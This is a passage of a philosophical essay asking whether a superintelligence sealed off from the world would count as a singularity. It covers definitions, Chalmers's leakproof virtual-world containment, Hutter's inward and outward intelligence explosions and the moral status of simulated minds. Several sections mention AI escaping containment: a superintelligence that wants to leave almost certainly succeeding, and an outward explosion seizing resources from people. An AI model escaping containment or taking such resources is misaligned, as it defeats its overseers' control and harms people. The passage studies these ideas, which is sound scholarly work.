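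The sealed machine is a superintelligence. It can also meet the acceleration condition, since Eden allows acceleration to be growth in any of several quantities, including intelligence, computing power per dollar and economic output. Whether it meets the discontinuity condition is less clear, because Eden describes discontinuity in more than one way. He calls it a turning point in human history and cites von Neumann's remark, which would exclude the machine. But he also compares it to an event horizon beyond which people cannot foresee events, and writes that the emergence of superintelligence marks a similar point. If that emergence is already a discontinuity, the formula has only two independent conditions, and a machine that improved itself rapidly in a sealed room satisfies both.

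Eden seems to want discontinuity to be a separate requirement, judging by his discussion of the physicist Eric Chaisson. Chaisson traces the evolution of galaxies, living things and aircraft with a single measure, the rate at which energy flows through each gram of a system. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence to be the next evolutionary leap, but sees no reason to think it more important than the complex systems that emerged earlier. Eden presents this as a powerful argument against singularity hypotheses. So, in Eden's scheme, someone can expect superintelligence and still deny that there will be a singularity.

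But Chaisson's view does not quite apply to the sealed room, because he judges importance on a cosmic scale, where all of human history is a short episode. On that scale, a superintelligence could overturn every human institution and still be one more step in the growth of complexity. He can therefore reject a cosmic discontinuity while accepting a break in human affairs, whereas the sealed machine causes neither.

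Eden also distinguishes a singularity of machines from one in which people become superintelligent by merging with technology. Enhancing people changes at least some human lives from the start, so it would be much harder for superintelligence to arrive that way without affecting anyone. The sealed room is therefore mainly a problem for definitions that allow the superhuman mind to be a machine.

### Being copied and being seen

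*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) adds two unusual requirements. Its abstract describes the singularity as the possibility of achieving a general artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence, and the sealed machine would fit that description. The body of the paper, however, requires that someone obtain the AI, that it be replicated, and that it be made visible. A single machine that nobody outside knows about would fail the last two conditions.

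They call obtaining the AI a necessary condition, and replication and visibility "sufficient" ones. A sufficient condition guarantees the result by itself, so taken literally, this would mean that anything visible produces a singularity, even without an AI. Since they also write that all three conditions have to hold, they presumably mean that each is necessary and that the three together are enough.

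Lara and colleagues give weak reasons for the extra conditions. For replication, they cite von Neumann's 1948 account of how a machine could copy itself, which shows that copying is possible but not that a singularity needs more than one machine. For visibility, they mention a legend about the discovery of irrational numbers and rely on a saying, which they put into verse, that a secret is safe with one person but is no longer a secret once three people know it. They conclude that nobody could keep such an AI secret.

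The saying supports, at most, a forecast that the AI would become visible. It gives no reason to deny that an unseen AI would be a singularity, and if every such AI became visible, the condition would exclude nothing. Even the forecast has an exception, because the saying's first line implies that a builder who worked alone could keep the secret.

Lara and colleagues then estimate probabilities for nine abilities, such as learning and creativity, from seven achievements in AI, including Deep Blue's victory at chess and the poker program Libratus. None of the nine abilities involves being copied or being seen, so neither extra condition affects the result. The average is 83 per cent, which they label the probability of the singularity and, in their conclusions, the chance that general AI will come about. The number deserves little trust, since they chose the underlying probabilities themselves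 and gave 50 per cent to any ability for which they had no evidence.

Whether people can see a superintelligence is also a separate question from whether it changes their lives. If the sealed room had a window, people could watch proofs appear on the machine's screen, find no use for them, and live as before. A hidden superintelligence might control every government and cause an upheaval that people noticed but could not explain. It would be strange to insist that no singularity had happened until someone found the machine.

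### Upheaval without a superhuman mind

A break in human affairs can also happen without a superhuman mind. Hanson counts the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution as singularities, and neither involved a thinking machine. The next singularity he forecasts does not require a machine more intelligent than a person either. He expects engineers to scan a human brain in fine detail and build a working computer model of it, with the mental powers of the person scanned. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

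To explain why this could transform the economy, Hanson imagines human tasks as a landscape and the tasks that machines do best as the sea around it. The sea has been rising for centuries, but it has covered relatively few jobs and has usually raised the value of the work still above water. If machines came close to human ability at nearly everything, the water would reach the edge of a wide plateau, and a small rise would then flood a huge number of jobs at once. Growth would accelerate because people can build machines much faster than they can raise and educate workers. The cost of these machine workers would also fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would make them improve faster.

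Output could then double in months or less, and wages could fall too low for most people to live on, while the most intelligent beings on Earth were still people and copies of people. Such an economy would meet the transformation criterion but not the existence criterion. Together with the sealed room, it shows that a superhuman mind and an upheaval in human affairs can each occur without the other. Definitions that require both, such as Transpolitica's four conditions, exclude both cases. Vinge would probably not have called Hanson's economy a singularity unless the copies ran much faster than human brains, which he would have called "weak superhumanity".

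The upheaval might even come from people expecting a superhuman mind. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they believe the technological one is approaching. One of his examples of a belief's power is a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, a widespread belief that superhuman AI was close could set off political conflict or revolution before anyone had built it.

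For Jedlička, the reaction has to be strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation would not be enough. The technological singularity might still follow if people ignored the warnings. But the reaction could also stop the research, and the prospect of the machine would then have caused a break in human history even though nobody built it.

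## Whether a superintelligence can be cut off from the world

Every running machine affects something, so "changed nothing" must mean that the superintelligence left some particular thing unchanged. The phrase has at least four possible meanings, each describing a different kind of isolation.

- Physical isolation: the machine leaves no trace of any sort on its surroundings.
- Informational isolation: nothing comes out from which anyone could learn what the machine is or what it is thinking.
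- Practical isolation: nobody acts differently because of the machine.
- Historical isolation: a few people may act differently, but human affairs take no new course.

### How much isolation each definition needs

No running computer can be physically isolated. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a fixed amount of matter turning into ever more efficient computers. He expects that outsiders could still monitor some coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties after losing track of everything else, but doubts they could connect those readings with intelligence.

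If he is right, informational isolation is possible in a reasonable sense, as long as nothing that comes out distinguishes the machine from an ordinary server. Strictly speaking, even the power supply carries information, because an engineer who reads the electricity meter learns how hard the processors are working. But a weather model on the same hardware could produce the same reading.

Practical and historical isolation must also allow for ordinary side effects. Somebody has to pay for the electricity, and a guard at the door might otherwise have had a different job. Weather is chaotic, so warm air from the building, like warm air from any office heater, will eventually affect which storms form, and therefore which flights leave on time and which couples meet. Historical isolation excludes only a change in human life on the scale that Ulam or Kurzweil had in mind.

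A superintelligence that is isolated in a stronger sense is usually isolated in the weaker senses too. The exception is a reaction like Jedlička's social singularity, which requires only that people believe in the machine, even if nothing leaves the room.

The table shows how much isolation it takes, under each criterion, before a superintelligence fails to count as a singularity.

| Criterion | Isolation needed for there to be no singularity |
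|---|---|
| Existence | No amount is enough |
| Explosion | No amount is enough, if the machine went through an intelligence explosion |
| Transformation | Historical isolation |
| Prediction | Practical isolation, if forecasts have to go wrong; complete ignorance of the machine, if people only have to lose their grounds for trusting forecasts |
| Visibility | Informational isolation, if being observable is enough; otherwise, people only have to fail to notice |

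Keeping everyone unaware of a superintelligence is harder than sealing it in a room, because its builders know what they started. They would have to be wrong about what it was. For example, they might leave a modest learning program running on a forgotten server and never suspect that it had become superintelligent.

Practical isolation is enough to make the existence and transformation criteria give different results, and it breaks no law of physics. The remaining question is whether a superintelligence could exist in such isolation or whether the idea is flawed.

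### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers arrived at the idea of a sealed singularity by thinking about safety. Machines with bodies in our world could compete with people for space and energy, or physically harm them. He suggests creating AI and AI+ in a virtual world, simulated on a computer, where they can do as they like without acting directly on ours. The builders would choose that world's laws so that nothing its inhabitants did could let them out. Inside it, AI+ systems could create more capable systems over many cycles until there was AI++. People would watch from outside and decide whether the inhabitants were safe to release.

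He then argues that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI must affect people in some way to be useful or interesting to them, and at a minimum they must be able to observe it. But as soon as they look into the virtual world, information passes from that world into theirs and affects them.

This argument shows that a singularity cannot be both leakproof and useful to the people outside. It does not show that a leakproof singularity is impossible, because one could take place with nobody watching. Chalmers calls a leakproof singularity an "unattainable ideal" for a separate reason. He predicts that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed, but that prediction doesn't apply to one that has no wish to leave.

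The word "leakproof" seems to have had a looser meaning at first. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, describes the conference talk where Chalmers presented the idea. In Wood's account, the main aim was to stop information from getting into the simulation. People would need to see what was happening inside, but the minds there must not be able to see how people reacted. Darren Reynolds, a reader of Wood's post, took the word more strictly to mean that no information ever comes out, and asked what the point of running such a simulation would be.

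A singularity inside a sealed simulation might serve none of its builders' interests and still happen, just as a firework still explodes in an empty desert. The simulation's inhabitants might also have interests of their own. Chalmers writes that if they were conscious, switching the simulation off would be a form of genocide, which would hardly be true if nothing important could happen inside it.

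Chalmers still calls the pointless kind a singularity, as his definition requires, and in his 2012 reply he says that most simulations in the history of the universe will probably run unobserved. He was answering the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who had suggested that we are probably simulated ourselves and that our creators would destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings might start millions of simulated universes at once, leave them running unattended, and gather statistics at the end. He thinks such simulations could pose little danger to their creators, because the greatest risk of leakage comes from observation.

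A simulation left running overnight can be leakproof until morning and still have a point, because somebody will use the results. If an intelligence explosion takes place in it during the night, then by Chalmers's definition a singularity has happened by the time the researchers arrive, even if they delete the files unread.

The example also conflicts with his claim that systems with superintelligent outputs will transform the rest of the world. If many of these overnight universes contained superintelligences, most of them might have almost no effect on the world running them. His claim is more plausible as a forecast about the first superintelligences that people build, because their builders are unlikely to ignore them.

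### Room to grow

A virtual world has to give its inhabitants the means to improve themselves, and Chalmers sees a difficulty in both of the obvious ways to build one. The builders could simulate a whole physical world, including the inhabitants' brains. The inhabitants could then study their brains and design better ones, but the simulation would take an enormous amount of computation. Alternatively, the builders could give the world a simple physics and run the minds as separate programs, as existing virtual worlds often do. This takes much less computation, but inhabitants who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brains. Chalmers expects they would become dualists like Descartes, believing that the mind is separate from the body. To improve themselves, they would need some special way to inspect and reprogram their own minds, or they would have to build computers inside their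 world and design AI on those, which would again take a lot of computation.

Either way, the computer that runs the simulation limits how fast and how capable the inhabitants can become. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on fixed computing resources, even if the algorithms improve. The builders might avoid this limit by supplying far more hardware at the start than the first inhabitants could use. If they instead added machines whenever the inhabitants ran short, events inside the simulation would be affecting what the builders do, and the practical isolation would be lost.

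These obstacles would hinder an intelligence explosion in a sealed room. They matter less for the existence criterion, because builders who assembled a superintelligence directly would not need to let it grow.

### Heylighen's objection

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of the commentators on Chalmers's paper, made a more serious objection in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argued that intelligence depends on constant interaction with the outside world through senses and actions, so a mind with no senses, no actions and no real world could not be superintelligent. He compared such a mind to a car in an exhibition hall, which may have a powerful engine but has no road to drive on.

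If Heylighen is right, the sealed machine fails even the existence criterion. There would then have been no singularity under any of the five criteria, so the case would no longer distinguish between definitions.

He also used arithmetic to show that a process that takes its own results as input need not explode. Starting from 100 and repeatedly taking the square root gives 10, 3.16, 1.77 and 1.33 (cut to two decimals), and the results get ever closer to 1.

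The example is correct, but the outcome depends on the operation. Squaring runs through the same numbers in the opposite direction, from about 1.33 up to 100 and then to 10,000. Shrinking steps do not rule out superintelligence either. Suppose that the numbers in Heylighen's sequence are the factors by which successive generations multiply their intelligence. The gains dwindle towards nothing, but together they approach

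100 × 10 × 3.16 × 1.77 × … = 100^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 100² = 10,000.

That is a hundred times the increase Chalmers suggests as a threshold for superintelligence. To rule out an explosion, Heylighen needs a reason to think the process would level off early. According to Chalmers, Heylighen's reason is a lack of values, which would slow progress as a shortage of energy might. Presumably a mind with no body to look after and no surroundings to cope with would have little reason to work on one problem rather than another.

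Chalmers replies that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can provide them. They could give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. The simulation would need more computing power than a brain alone, and he allows roughly an extra century for it. He gives the same answer about values. The only reason Heylighen gives for expecting an AI to lack values is that they need a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

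A robot living among people would not be cut off from the world, so only the simulated surroundings are relevant to the case of the sealed room. The disagreement is then about whether a simulated world can be rich enough. Some readers of Wood's post doubted that it can. Martin Budden thought it arrogant to assume that people could make a simulation interesting enough for minds more advanced than their own, and he expected intelligence to evolve faster in contact with the real world. Another commenter, gwern, predicted that any virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data and meddling from outside.

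Hutter's example of a virtual world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games supports part of the objection. Tic-tac-toe has a best strategy, and no inhabitant could behave more intelligently than by following it. Chess has a best strategy too, but finding it takes so much computation that players could keep improving for as long as the simulation ran. A simple enough environment would therefore prevent superintelligence from developing, but a world does not have to resemble ours to offer harder and harder problems. Other minds can also supply them, since competitors become harder to beat as they improve.

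Heylighen's requirement that an intelligence have a body is dated. Programs that learned mainly from text, without limbs and at first without senses, now hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. They are evidence against the need for direct physical experience, but not against the need for some connection with the world. The text they learned from is an enormous record of what people with bodies have seen, done and argued about, so they learned about the world second-hand.

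The sealed machine could have had that connection. It can take in information and still have no effect on human affairs, as long as nothing of consequence comes out. It might have learned from libraries and cameras before its builders sealed it, or it might still receive a daily newspaper. Chalmers wants to keep information about people away from it for safety, but none of the criteria requires this. Heylighen could answer that a mind also needs to act and see what happens, but a simulated laboratory would let it do so.

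### Intelligence as a capacity

Heylighen's car is fast even on display, because "fast" describes what it would do on a road. Chalmers defines intelligence as the same kind of capacity.

The best-known formal definition treats intelligence in this way. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares definitions from psychology and AI research and condenses them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives signals from its surroundings, called perceptions, and sends signals back, called actions. Some perceptions are rewards, which indicate how well the agent is doing.

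To turn this into mathematics, they take the wide range to be every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that simpler environments count for more, in order to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over all the environments μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is also between 0 and 1.

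Suppose there are only three environments, with programs one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in them scores 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70. If its builders lock it in the third environment for good, it will never earn the 0.9 or the 0.8, but its score is still 0.70, because the formula depends on what the agent would earn in each environment and not on which one it is in.

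*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this among the definitions that treat intelligence as a relationship between an agent and its environment. Here the relationship is with every environment in which the agent could find itself, so cutting a machine off from the world would not make it less intelligent. Other definitions in the same group give actual surroundings a larger role. The AI researcher Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A sealed machine could meet that definition too, if its simulated world still surprised it.

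Legg and Hutter consider an agent that has no goal, or no desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment. They allow that it might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but add that nobody could observe its intelligence, which would have no practical consequence. They then set this kind of intelligence aside in favour of "the concrete kind that interests us", which an agent shows by pursuing an objective. Like Chalmers's remark about pointlessness, this is a statement about what is worth studying. Their description of the inactive agent also does not fit the machine in the virtual world, which pursues goals and affects its environment, although that environment is not ours.

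A critic could object that the formula gives our world too little weight. If the shortest program that produced our world were 1,000 bits long, an agent that failed completely here would lose less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ of a point. An agent that did well in almost every simpler environment would probably do well here too, but the formula does not require it. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) notes that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel prefers to speak of achieving "complex goals in complex environments", which emphasizes the real world more than Hutter's approach does. Hutter allows that a tiny difference in score might decide which of two agents survives or transforms the universe.

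Goertzel's version gives our world more weight, but it still concerns what a machine is able to do. This raises the question of whether a machine that has never dealt with our world could achieve anything in it. A mind that developed in a simulation might know nothing about human bodies, and so be unable to cure a cold when it first gained access to our world.

Legg and Hutter discuss a similar problem with intelligence tests, most of which measure what people already know and can do. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may score low. If intelligence is the capacity to learn and adapt, they argue, it would be a mistake to call that person unintelligent. They treat the ability to solve a hard problem at once as a matter of experience, and intelligence as the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. By this standard, the sealed machine can be superintelligent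 and ignorant of medicine, if it would master the subject much faster than any human given the chance.

Isolation can remove some of a machine's abilities without changing the machine itself. In the same way, a key can no longer open a door once someone changes the lock, even though the key's shape is the same. The power to transform human society depends on cables, customers and people willing to listen, so the sealed machine may not have it at present. Its intelligence is more like the shape of the key. The definition of superintelligence therefore does not support the transformation criterion, because a machine can have everything that makes it superintelligent and still lack what it would need to change the world.

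Nobody could confirm that the machine had this capacity while the room was sealed. Even if researchers opened the door, they could not measure it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* points out that the formula is a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to real agents, so researchers would have to test the machine on a sample of problems and estimate the rest. A program that had beaten every rival in its own virtual world could turn out to be a specialist, like Deep Blue, which Hutter describes as unable to do anything except play chess. In that case, the room never contained a superintelligence. If the machine instead learned each new subject faster than any human expert, the researchers would have good evidence that it had been superintelligent before they opened the door.

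## An intelligence explosion seen from inside and from outside

If an intelligence explosion in a sealed room takes place in a simulated world, that world's inhabitants might observe it, as well as people outside the room. Hutter uses "insiders" for software minds that take part in a singularity and "outsiders" for ordinary humans who watch at their usual speed. He argues that insiders might notice nothing unusual while outsiders see only noise. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

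Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, but he does not specify who must be able to observe the quantity, which makes this question hard to answer. An engineer with access to the hardware can measure processor speed, which the inhabitants of the simulation may be unable to detect. The engineer, however, may not understand any of the inhabitants' latest theorems, while the inhabitants can judge how good they are. If outsiders must be able to observe the change, a sealed singularity may be impossible by definition, but if any observer will do, the inhabitants may be enough.

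The word "infinite" matters less, because Hutter would accept converting the whole planet into computronium, the best possible computer for a given amount of matter, as a reasonable approximation to a true singularity.

### Inward and outward explosions

Computing power can grow in two ways. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into increasingly efficient computers, until it becomes computronium and can improve no further. In an outward explosion, the computers' efficiency stays the same but more and more matter turns into computers, until none is left within reach.

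After thirty doublings, an inward explosion would leave one rack of machines about a billion times as powerful as before, while an outward explosion would leave about a billion racks. Only the outward kind threatens bystanders, because it takes matter and energy they need. Hutter expects people to lose the competition for these resources and try to flee, which would work only for a while, since in theory only the speed of light limits the expansion. An inward explosion would not displace them. Hutter compares it to a black hole watched from a safe distance, and thinks it would come to look like an interesting event in physics rather than in society.

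An explosion in the sealed room would have to be inward. In Hutter's account, insiders send out blueprints, and robots in factories build the next machines. The room would therefore need its own factory, or it would have to open for deliveries. Chalmers thinks that even an inward explosion would probably have external effects, and that an outward one might at least involve a brief period of interaction with outsiders, "or alternatively, sudden death".

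### Faster minds in a faster world

In the speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the whole series fits into four calendar years. But the insiders experience every doubling as two years, so their history quickly becomes much longer than the outsiders'.

| Doublings completed | Calendar years passed | Insiders' years passed | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
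| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 times |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 times |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 8 times |
| 4 | 3.75 | 8 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3.996 | 20 | 1,024 times |

After the tenth doubling, about 34 hours remain before the four-year mark. If the pattern could continue without limit, the insiders' infinite future would fit into those 34 hours.

The insiders might notice none of this. A simulation runs in steps, and a faster computer gets through more steps per second. Suppose a simulated kettle takes a million steps to boil and a simulated person takes a thousand steps to wonder whether it has boiled. On a faster computer both happen sooner, but the person still has time to wonder a thousand times. Every clock in that world speeds up by the same factor, so no experiment there could reveal the change. The insiders could detect it only by observing the outside world, where, as Hutter points out, people would appear slower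 "but not dumber". At 1,024 times the original speed, one second on an outside clock would last about 17 minutes for the insiders.

Minds that sped up while their surroundings did not would have longer to think about each observation but would receive fewer observations per hour of thought, so Hutter expects their decisions to be better reasoned but less informed. Speeding up only the surroundings would do the reverse. The builders could also use the extra computing power to support a larger population. No individual would then become faster or much more intelligent, but the society as a whole might become more intelligent, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubts that this would continue without limit, because he sees no clear tendency for larger groups of people to make more intelligent decisions.

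Chalmers agrees that insiders might not detect a perfectly uniform speed explosion. But he expects real ones to be uneven, leaving some processes at their original speed for insiders to compare against. He also thinks better algorithms would bring qualitative differences that insiders could notice.

The uniform speed-up is a poor example of a hidden intelligence explosion. The insiders think the same thoughts in the same order as they would have on a slow computer, so by their own clocks they are no more intelligent than before. They notice no intelligence explosion because only their speed has increased. Insiders who did become more intelligent could find out by restoring an old copy of one of their minds and giving it a problem that they now find easy, or by rereading textbooks they once could not understand.

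### Noise

Outsiders would have a different problem, because the simulation would become too fast for them to follow. At first they could record events and replay them slowly, but at 1,024 times human speed, one day's recording would take nearly three years to watch. They would fall further behind with every doubling, and eventually their equipment would be too slow to make the recording. The insiders might slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can absorb only so much, and Hutter argues that a person who kept adding artificial parts to keep up would in effect become an insider.

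He also gives a reason from information theory for expecting outsiders to see noise. An advanced society has good reasons to compress its information, for instance to save memory. Compression works by finding a pattern and replacing it with a shorter description. A fully compressed message has no such patterns left, so it looks random.

A compressed signal, however, looks random only to someone who cannot reverse the compression. A compressed film looks like static until the right software decodes it. Outsiders who saw only noise would therefore know that they could not read the signal. They could not tell whether anything intelligent was going on inside, because the same kind of noise could come from compression or from a faulty machine.

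Hutter allows one exception, which he thinks is unlikely. If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, outsiders could follow a slowed-down recording quite well, and very little besides speed would have exploded.

### A singularity made by a choice of scale

Chess provides Hutter with a case in which everyone can observe the quantity and there is still a problem. A perfect way of playing chess exists in theory, so let a program that plays perfectly have an intelligence of 1. Suppose that the best program available at any time t before 1 has an intelligence of t. Progress is steady, and the programs approach perfection without any explosion. Now score each program by 1/(1 − I), where I is its intelligence on the old scale. At time t the best score is

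1/(1 − t).

This is 2 when t is 0.5, 10 when t is 0.9, and 1,000 when t is 0.999. It passes every finite number before t reaches 1. Anyone who can observe the old score can calculate the new one, so an observable quantity changes infinitely in finite time, although the programs are the same as before.

A change of scale can also make a singularity disappear. In the speed explosion, the insiders' speed at each doubling equals 4 divided by the number of calendar years left, so it grows without limit. If the engineers instead record how long a standard calculation takes, that time falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 with two years left and 0.25 with one year left. These points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at four years.

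Hutter prefers the original chess scale, because a program with a score only 0.001 higher is only a tiny bit more intelligent. This is sensible, but it relies on judging how much better one program is than another before choosing a scale. Chess players can check such a judgement against results, such as how often one program beats the other, but there is no single game that tests intelligence in general.

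A program that is better than every human on the first scale is also better on the second, and it overtakes them on the same date. The existence criterion therefore doesn't depend on the choice of scale, as long as it requires only a mind more intelligent than any human. The explosion criterion can depend on it, because the same series of improvements can look like steady progress on one scale and runaway growth on another. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence, as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, also requires a scale on which distances are meaningful.

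### Unobserved and unobservable

Hutter compares his question to the puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. The usual answer is that "sound" can mean either vibrating air or the experience of hearing, and the tree produces only the vibration. Hutter gives "intelligence explosion" only one meaning, rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, which corresponds to the vibration.

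A verificationist holds that a claim about the world has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. Most verificationists require only that the observation be possible. People could meaningfully claim that there were mountains on the far side of the moon before any spacecraft had gone there. Likewise, the keepers of the sealed room could open the door, test the machine and read its logs. A verificationist can therefore accept that an explosion happened on Tuesday even if the keepers don't look until Friday, or never look.

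The case is harder if someone melts the machine and burns the logs. A strict verificationist, who demands evidence that people could still collect, would have to say the claim has become meaningless. The same rule would make many ordinary claims about the past meaningless, such as claims about what Julius Caesar ate on a particular morning. A less strict verificationist would say the claim is still meaningful because someone in the room on Tuesday could have checked it.

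A realist would reply that whether an explosion happened depends on what the machine did and could do, and that the evidence affects only what people are justified in believing. On this view, the melted machine either went through an explosion or did not, and nobody will ever know which. The realist must therefore accept that a singularity could leave no trace, but this is no reason to believe that one has occurred.

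Suppose everything sped up, including every clock. Hutter writes that without an external clock there is "no net effect at all", and a verificationist would agree that nothing had happened, while a realist about absolute time might insist that something had. But the clocks outside the sealed room keep running at the old rate, so anyone with access to both the inside and the outside could establish that the insiders had lived through twenty years in four.

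It is tempting to infer that an unobservable event did not happen only if no observation by anyone could make a difference. That condition doesn't hold for Hutter's outsiders, who fail to recognise the explosion because human minds are slow and limited. A more capable mind might read the same signal easily. Someone could still apply the visibility criterion and refuse to call the event a singularity until people can see it, but verificationism doesn't justify that refusal.

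### If people are the insiders

Human beings might be living in a simulation. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, argues that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist and we would be doomed. In Chalmers's summary, the argument builds on one by Bostrom. If singularities are likely, superintelligent beings will probably create far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones. Suppose there are 999 simulated histories for every original, with equal populations, and nobody can tell which kind they are in. A person should then put the chance of being simulated at 99.9 per cent.

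Prinz intends this as an objection, since he thinks the reasoning proves too much, but the situation he describes is a useful test. A superintelligence would have existed throughout recorded history without people suspecting it. The singularity would already have happened by the existence criterion but not by the transformation criterion, because human affairs have continued in their familiar form the whole time. Still, it would be misleading to say that the superintelligence had no effect on us, since it would have produced our entire world.

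Chalmers responds to the fear that our creators would destroy us by saying that most simulations probably run unobserved. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues instead that we should expect the simulators to monitor us, although humans may leave some of their own simulations unmonitored. We have no evidence about how simulators behave that would settle the disagreement. In a footnote to his original paper, Chalmers suggests that builders might decide what to do with a simulated world when its inhabitants start to design systems as intelligent as themselves. He adds that our world may not be far from that point, but thinks it more likely that, if we are simulated, ours is one of billions of simulations running unattended.

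Even if he is right about that, he has answered only half of Prinz's argument. Unattended simulations still have builders, and if the builders are superintelligent, a superintelligence already exists.

### The moral status of insiders

Suppose the builders of a simulated town of 10,000 people leave it running for eight hours overnight at 1,024 times normal speed. By morning the inhabitants will have lived a combined total of more than 9,000 years. If they are conscious, that is a great deal of happiness or misery, even if nothing changes for anyone outside the simulation.

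Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an insider named Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company makes from scans of thousands of volunteers. She goes through the computational equivalent of several million years of biological processing before her thinking resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about another million before it becomes coherent. The company then tests her in a secure virtual environment, while most people outside ignore or reject the idea that emulations are conscious. If Emma is conscious during that time, something terrible may have happened before the public has any reason to notice.

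Whether software can be conscious is unresolved. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. For current language models, its results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions used and is not an established range of probabilities. They also treat intelligence and consciousness as separable in principle, though they think the two may tend to go together in practice. If intelligence can exist without consciousness, an intelligence explosion could take place without anyone experiencing anything. Hutter, one of the report's co-authors, wrote in 2012 that he believed any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious.

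*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends a theory on which only biological, self-organising systems have experiences. On that theory, an AI pleading for its life is only producing sophisticated output, so its owner may switch it off, and the simulated town would contain nobody who could be harmed. Readers who do not accept the theory's metaphysics have little reason to accept that unplugging the AI is permissible.

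Consciousness may not be the right test, either. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes the sentientist view, on which a being matters morally in its own right if and only if it is sentient. It proposes asking whether an AI's states are good or bad for it (their valence), as a more tractable question than whether the AI is conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who think an AI could have well-being or moral standing without any experiences, for example because it has sufficiently complex preferences and goals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now.

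Hutter predicts that people will place little value on virtual lives because copying them will be so cheap. He observes that players risk their lives freely in games because they can start again. He concludes that it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill AIs if they are plentiful or have backups. His prediction about attitudes is plausible, but the ethical conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the amount an owner would pay to replace an insider doesn't measure what the insider would lose by being deleted. A backup does reduce the harm, since a mind restored from yesterday's copy loses only a day, but a deleted mind isn't helped by there being plenty of others.

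Abundance could also make matters worse. Chandaria and colleagues discuss the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that if people can copy conscious systems and run them at high speed, those systems might suffer on an unprecedented scale. On his account, suffering requires consciousness, a sense that the experience is one's own, negative states, and an inability to recognise those states as mere representations. If builders could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, they would remove the risk.

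Chalmers suggests that the builders of a simulation with conscious inhabitants could slow down its clock while they work on something else, instead of switching it off. This is much gentler because, if everything in the simulation slows down together, the inhabitants won't notice and will lose nothing they could measure. They wouldn't notice a pause either, but a permanent pause would deprive them of the same future as deletion would. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises the related questions of what it would mean morally to turn a conscious AI off temporarily, copy it, or confine it to an environment we choose.

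Protecting insiders may be incompatible with sealing them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights, and suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests and a wish to leave their circumstances. This would help an insider only if someone outside received the message, which complete informational isolation would prevent.

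This gives people a reason to care about a superintelligence that changes nothing in human affairs, but it doesn't settle whether to call it a singularity, because something can matter morally without being a singularity, and the reverse. Emma's millions of years might matter enormously, yet nothing in the story up to that point requires her to be more intelligent than a person. A sealed machine without experiences or interests could go through a complete intelligence explosion with no one inside whose welfare could matter.

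Moral status could affect the answer indirectly, by changing whose lives count as human affairs. Hutter imagines a virtual world whose first inhabitants are uploaded human minds. If they are still people, an upheaval in their world affects human lives, and the transformation criterion might apply. But it would apply because of the upheaval. A village of conscious uploads that lived in peace for a thousand simulated years without changing its customs would not have had a singularity, even though its inhabitants would matter just as much.

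## Dormant, unwilling, departed and withheld superintelligences

A superintelligence could leave human affairs unchanged even if nobody confined it. It might be switched off, or it might run freely and not care to do anything. It might leave, wait for a very long time, or belong to people who hardly use it. None of these cases depends on confinement, so Vinge's doubts about confinement don't count against them. Novelists and astronomers have worked out several of them in more detail than philosophers have.

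### Not running

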